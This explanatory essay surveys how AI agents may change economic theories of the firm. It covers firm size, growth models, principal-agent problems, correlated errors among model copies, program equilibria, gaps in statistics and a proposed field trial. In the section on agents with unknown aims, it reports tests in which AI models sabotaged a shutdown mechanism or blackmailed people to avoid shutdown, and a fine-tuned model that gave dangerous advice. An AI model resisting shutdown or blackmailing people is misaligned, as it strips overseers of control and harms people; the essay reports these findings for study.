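When coordination (y) is below 1, a growing market gains more firms rather than bigger ones, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. When y is above 1, the cost of producing a large quantity Q with AI grows in proportion to Q^(1/y), and in a large enough market almost all production moves to firms about as big as the market. But the advantage of size can be small. If y is 1.05, doubling output lowers the cost of each unit by only about 3%, compared with 23% if y is 1.6. A bakery with 3% higher costs than a giant rival could survive by being closer to its customers or making better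 bread.

Imas and colleagues accept that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over the economy in practice. In the model, a firm can rent any number of AI copies at the same price, but a real firm that tried to supply a whole economy might push up the price of chips and electricity.

A dominant firm might not stay large. Once it can supply everyone who wants its product, further improvements in coordination let it do the same work with fewer agents. In the model, firm size therefore jumps when coordination passes 1 and later falls. A company could end up supplying a whole market with few employees and a shrinking number of agents, so neither number would show how much of the market it controlled.

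## What economists cannot yet model or measure

Imas and colleagues had to invent the numbers in their model of firm size, and most models of AI and firms have the same weakness. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal thought economic models were also falling behind the technology, so they proposed a research agenda in *The Economics of Transformative AI* in 2024. One group of their 16 questions concerned decision rights. They expected organisations to change if AI made information far cheaper to process, and asked which decision rights would shift and what new kinds of organisation might appear.

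The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then held a conference at Stanford in September 2025 for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. They told contributors to assume that AI as capable as the best human minds already exists and work out what follows in their own fields, as they explain in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*. In one of the resulting chapters, Hadfield and Koh concluded that economists will need "new methods and theories" to predict what AI agents do. They worry that small differences between people and AI agents can grow when many of them interact. Small errors in a model of one agent could then become large errors in predictions about a firm or market full of them.

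### Growth models without organisations

Models of economic growth usually treat a firm as a formula that turns inputs into output. Chatterji and colleagues write a version with AI as

Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I)

where Y is output, K is capital such as ovens, L is labour and I is machine intelligence. AI can raise output directly, as one more input in F, or by making all the inputs more productive, through A. Task models add more detail by splitting work into tasks and asking which ones machines can do more cheaply. Neither kind of model normally includes who gives instructions to whom, or which tasks a firm buys from others.

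Even a cost forecast can be wrong if it leaves out changes in how a firm works. Suppose designing accounts for 20% of a cake shop's costs, and AI halves the cost of designing. A task model would predict a saving of 10%. But if customers can now see their cake on a screen before they order it, the shop might also stop baking cakes for display, saving the 15% of its costs that went on unsold cakes. The total saving would be 25%, and the task model would miss most of it because it doesn't include the decision to stop baking display cakes.

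Forecasters misjudged earlier technologies in the same way. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, Bryan (2025) imagines a farmer in 1885 trying to predict what electricity and the petrol engine will do for agriculture. The farmer could easily foresee an electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market. The tractor and the electric water pump mattered much more, but they took decades to spread. Tractors needed new ploughs, mechanics and larger farms, and larger farms needed grain silos and railway sidings.

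Chatterji and colleagues suggest modelling a firm as a network of steps instead of a single formula. Suppose a bakery can design 30 cakes a day, bake 25 and decorate 20. If AI doubles the number it can design, the bakery still sells only 20. If AI doubles the number it can decorate, the bakery sells 25, the most it can bake. Chatterji and colleagues therefore expect the first gains to come near the end of a process, where fewer later steps can hold them up. Larger gains require new paths through the network.

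### Workers whose aims nobody knows

Models of contracts start from assumptions about what people want. In Holmström's theory of teams, for example, the owner knows that workers would rather rest, and can set a reward large enough to get them to work.

Developers know what they rewarded an AI agent for in training, but they cannot be sure what the agent learned to pursue. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into computer code. The model also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated matters, and suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. Economists would not have expected this from the theory of incentives.

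An AI agent has no wish to rest, but it may still pursue a goal other than its owner's. An economist who overlooks this might advise a bakery to stop checking its purchasing agent's work. Suppose the bakery first tests the agent on 1,000 flour orders, and it picks the cheapest mill every time. If later orders resemble the tests, the bakery can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of them will go wrong. But the agent may have learned to buy from whichever mill replies first, which in the tests was always the cheapest. If so, it will overpay on every order once an expensive mill becomes the fastest to reply. An economist looking for the agent's private interest would not find the cause, because the agent gains nothing by overpaying.

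Economists disagree about how new this problem is. Bryan considers it similar to the ordinary problem of getting an employee to do what the employer wants, with the added work of explaining the task. Shahidi and colleagues consider it broader. They point out that in the standard problem, the employer's wishes are known and the difficulty is stopping a self-interested employee from shirking. With an AI agent, someone also has to find out what the user wants, and the user may be unable to say.

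Bryan's view works well when an owner can list the aims an agent might have. An economist can then give each aim a probability and design checks to match. The view works less well for the flour buyer, because the bakery never considered that speed might be one of the agent's aims.

AI agents might also resist correction. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. An employee can also refuse an instruction, but economists who model the firm assume that the owner can dismiss her.

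### Copies that err together

Firms often ask a second person to check the first, which works best if the two make different mistakes. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, two managers who would each approve 30% of bad ideas let through only 9% if both must agree. If their judgements are correlated, the share becomes

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where p is the 30% and r is the correlation, from 0 for unrelated judgements to 1 for identical ones. At r = 0.5 the two managers approve 19.5% of bad ideas. If both are copies of one AI model that always reach the same verdict, they approve 30%, and the second check is worthless. A firm that relied on the original model would expect the check to stop 70% of the bad ideas that the first manager had approved.

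Copies of the same AI model in different firms can make the same mistake at once. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Economists have models of how such failures spread through banks and supply chains, but these models usually start with a full description of how each participant learns and chooses. Nobody has such a description for a large language model in an unfamiliar situation, so Hadfield and Koh ask for methods that give reliable answers without it.

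### Agents that read each other's code

People cannot read each other's thoughts before making a deal, but an AI agent might be able to read another agent's program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which players choose programs that can read one another, and he called a stable result a "program equilibrium".

Suppose the two bakeries that sell the same cake now compete only once, at a street fair. As before, each earns $500 if both charge $20, but if only one charges $18, it earns $800 and the other earns nothing. If both charge $18, each earns $400. A bakery therefore earns more by charging $18 whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both will. The threat of retaliation cannot keep the price at $20 because the bakeries will not compete again.

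Suppose each bakery now hands its pricing to a program that charges $20 if the other bakery's program is identical and $18 otherwise. If both use this program, each charges $20 and earns $500. If one bakery switches to any other program, its rival charges $18 and the bakery that switched can earn at most $400. Neither gains by switching, so the price stays at $20 even though the bakeries compete only once. A competition authority that worried only about repeated dealings would miss this.

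Code that others can read could also change what a firm does itself and what it buys from others. In Williamson's theory, the fear of hold-up can lead a bakery to buy its mill. If the mill could inspect the code of the bakery's purchasing agent and see that it could not demand a discount after the mill had bought a specialised machine, the mill might invest without a merger. An economist who saw only the specialised machine would wrongly predict a merger.

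An agent can rely on reading another agent's code only if that code is what runs. Companies also keep their agents' instructions secret, and nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do from the billions of numbers inside it. Computer scientists have therefore begun to study agents that simulate one another instead of reading code.

Hadfield and Koh note that an AI agent could gain by choosing not to store something it has seen. Firms now keep some work in-house because sharing it with outsiders would reveal their secrets. A bakery might let a supplier's agent examine a secret recipe and quote a price if the agent could prove that it would forget the recipe afterwards. But economists find games with imperfect memory hard to analyse, and disagree about what counts as the best strategy in some of them.

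### What the statistics leave out

Better theory would still need data to test it. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a chapter in which Coyle and Poquiz warn that official figures for national output, designed for an industrial economy, miss free digital goods and improvements in personalised services. Those gaps affect measures of how much an economy produces. Other gaps affect what researchers can learn about how firms are organised:

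| Question about a firm | What official statistics usually record | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where is its boundary? | Its sites, sales, employees and total purchases | Which tasks it has stopped or started doing itself |
| Who decides? | Job titles and pay | Who may set a price, hire someone or change a supplier |
| How does work pass from one person to another? | Hours worked | Who hands work to whom, and how often it comes back |
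| What do AI agents do? | Whether the firm uses AI, and perhaps what it spends on software | Which decisions agents make, and how often people overrule them |

Even a standard measure of the firm boundary can mislead. Economists often use value added (a firm's sales minus what it buys from others) as a share of sales. Suppose a bakery sells $100,000 of bread and cakes a year and buys $60,000 of goods and services, including $6,000 of bookkeeping, so its share is 40%. If an AI agent that costs $600 a year replaces the bookkeeper, the share rises to 45.4%. The increase looks like work moving inside the firm, which is correct in this case. But the share would rise just as much if the bookkeeper cut her price to $600 and nothing else changed.

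The 2024 research agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues has the same gap. It lists indicators of AI's progress and effects, from computing power and energy use to wages, interest rates and market concentration. None of them measures who makes the decisions inside firms, although the agenda treats the allocation of decision rights as a core question. The closest indicators, market concentration and the rates at which companies form and fail, describe industries rather than how firms work internally.

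Researchers can collect the missing facts, as Bloom and colleagues' interviews with plant managers and the US Census data on predictive analytics show. But such surveys are rare, and these two predate AI agents.

Rothschild divides AI's effects into three stages. People first use AI for particular tasks, then spend their time differently within the same process, and finally rebuild the process around AI. Most early research covers the first stage, and work on the second has begun. He thinks that until the third stage arrives, researchers can only theorise about it or record how things work now, so that they can recognise the change when it comes.

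AI agents may be easier to study than people in some ways. Their messages and actions can leave a complete record, though the firm that owns it may not share it. Hadfield and Koh add that laboratory experiments on agents are cheap and can run on a huge scale, with stakes like those in real markets. Students in experiments on human bargaining usually play for a few dollars. But results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

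Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest testing policies in simulated economies where AI agents stand in for people. Such simulations need care because, as with the two copied managers, a thousand simulated shopkeepers that run on one model may all make the same mistake, while real shopkeepers would make different ones.

### A study that could isolate AI's effect

When a firm adopts AI and starts buying more from outside, the cause may be higher interest rates or a new chief executive rather than AI. Coase's rule, that a firm does work itself when this costs less than buying it on the market, suggests a way to separate AI's effect from the others. Researchers could randomly give firms a tool for organising work inside (such as scheduling software), a tool for using the market (such as software that vets suppliers), both, or neither.

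The unit of the study would be one task at one firm, such as bookkeeping at a particular bakery. The main outcome would be who does the task two years later. Researchers would have to decide in advance how to classify work done by an AI agent. A sensible rule is to count the work as inside the firm if its own staff direct the agent, and outside if the firm buys a finished result. Researchers could check the answers against payrolls, invoices and the agents' records. They would also ask managers and headquarters separately who could change the supplier, since decision rights can change even when the firm boundary does not.

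With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Tools the firm received | Tasks bought outside, before | Tasks bought outside, two years later | Effect of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 34% | – |
| For organising inside | 30% | 29% | −5 points |
| For using the market | 30% | 42% | +8 points |
| Both | 30% | 35% | +1 point |

Firms without the tools also bought more, so four points of the change had other causes. A researcher who looked only at firms with the market tool would credit it with 12 points instead of eight. One who looked only at firms with both tools would see a rise of five points, four of which would have happened anyway.

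The study would have to be fairly large. If each firm supplied ten tasks, and changes in tasks at the same firm were only slightly correlated, researchers would need about 110 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of eight points. They would need about four times as many firms to detect an effect of four points.

Randomly assigning AI tools to firms would not solve every problem. A tool that helps firms use the market may work much better once suppliers have agents too, and a trial with a few scattered firms would not show this. Researchers could give the tools to every firm in some towns and none in others, but they would then need many towns. Firms would also buy AI of their own, which researchers could not control. A two-year trial would be too short to show the full effect of a technology like the tractor, which required new farms as well as new machines.

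### The case for the existing tools

Chatterji and colleagues describe conditions in which economists could keep their theory as it is. Suppose firms rent AI in a competitive market, as they rent vans. A bakery then rents AI until another hour of it brings in only as much as it costs. Firms that adapt more cheaply than their competitors earn extra profit for a time, which standard theory also covers. AI might be enormously valuable, but economists would mainly have to measure its effects, and could use AI to help them.

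Shahidi and colleagues agree that "the forces at play are familiar to economists". They expect AI agents to change what different activities cost, and supply and demand to determine what follows. Bryan thinks the hardest obstacles will be organisational and legal, and economists have long studied these too. An AI agent might write a 20,000-page contract that covers far more events than any contract written by people could. Someone would still have to sign it, and a court would have to decide whether to hold that person to terms nobody could read. Employees may also hide information from the agent or try to sway its choices, as they do now with managers.

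The older models have worked well so far. Ide and Talamàs added AI agents to Garicano's hierarchy, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig added AI to the ownership model of Grossman, Hart and Moore, and both pairs reached results that were far from obvious. Sah and Stiglitz's model needed only one extra term to account for shared errors. Even a program equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium in a game where the players choose programs instead of prices. Economists have also changed their assumptions before without abandoning their methods. An Australian Treasury lecture (2026) on eight assumptions that AI may unsettle describes how economists added information to their models of individual markets and later revised their theory of growth.

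The essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* calls most economic modelling of a world with artificial general intelligence "irrelevant or actively misleading" because economists change the numbers in their models but leave the structure alone. It accepts that this habit served economists well with earlier technologies, when technologists kept predicting transformations that did not happen.

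Later in the same chapter, Chatterji and colleagues give the critics some support, writing that many leading theories of the firm would need reconsidering. If machines carried out most transactions, the risk of human opportunism might matter less, which would weaken Williamson's reason for bringing work inside the firm. Firms have also avoided sharing valuable ideas with suppliers, but they lose little by contracting out if AI can work out a competitor's secrets anyway. Economists might also have to reverse their usual assumption that firms can change their workforce quickly and their capital slowly, since software can be copied instantly.

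The two positions are compatible. The existing theory of production can treat AI as another input that firms buy, but the theory of the firm has more to explain because AI may also make decisions and deals. Chatterji and colleagues also assume that AI falls short of an all-knowing planner. Such a planner could make firms obsolete as a unit of study.

A familiar theory can also be correct and still not explain where a firm's boundary falls. Agrawal and colleagues describe the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues as exploring a moment when transaction costs approach zero and firm boundaries dissolve. But Coase's rule compares the cost of arranging a task in the market with the cost of arranging it inside the firm, and AI may reduce both. If the task costs 30 cents to arrange in the market and 20 cents inside, Coase's rule favors keeping it inside, but a ten-cent difference will hardly affect anyone's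 decision. Tax, liability or access to data would then determine the boundary, and economists would have to build their models around those factors.

### New problems and old neglect

Some of these gaps existed long before AI. Simon complained in 1991 that economists neglected organisations, and the tractor and the electric motor had already shown how much this neglect can affect a forecast. Statistical offices could have asked decades ago who sets prices in a chain of shops. Shared errors also predate AI, as when banks that use the same risk model fail together. Exact copies of an AI system make the problem more extreme, but economists already have the mathematics for it.

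Three newer problems are agents whose aims even their makers do not know, agents that can read one another's programs, and a kind of knowledge that Chatterji and colleagues call machine-tacit. They illustrate the older, human kind of tacit knowledge with the Matsushita Electric Company, whose engineers were trying to build a home bread-making machine in 1985. The dough baked unevenly, and the engineers could not find out why by X-raying a master baker's loaves. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, spent months as the baker's apprentice in an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After another year of work, the machine could do the same, and other engineers could build on the technique because someone had put it into words.

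An AI model that learned to knead dough from recordings could pass the skill to a million machines without anyone discovering that it depends on twisting the dough. Most theories treat knowledge as either written down and easy to share, or held by one person and hard to pass on. Machine-tacit knowledge fits neither description because it is easy to copy but hard to explain. A firm's headquarters could own such knowledge, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, and still not know when it would fail.

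Economists will need help with some of these questions. If large models are social technologies like markets and bureaucracies, as Farrell and colleagues argue, then political scientists, sociologists and historians have long studied similar systems. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. An economist of transaction costs would measure how much cheaper this made trade. But the owners of the grain stores could mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to raise it to a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical.

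An AI model that grades suppliers or summarises reports could cause similar disputes. Computer scientists can help find out which information the model discards. Political scientists know how officials behave when superiors judge them by a number. In China, provincial officials whose careers depended on growth figures found ways to improve the figures. Staff whose head office reads AI summaries may similarly learn to write their reports to suit the model.

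The old gaps are easier to close than the new ones. It takes no new theory to add a few questions to an existing business survey about who may set a price or choose a supplier, and whether an AI agent does so. Closing these gaps is also more urgent, because once firms have rebuilt their work around agents, nobody will be able to record how they made decisions before.
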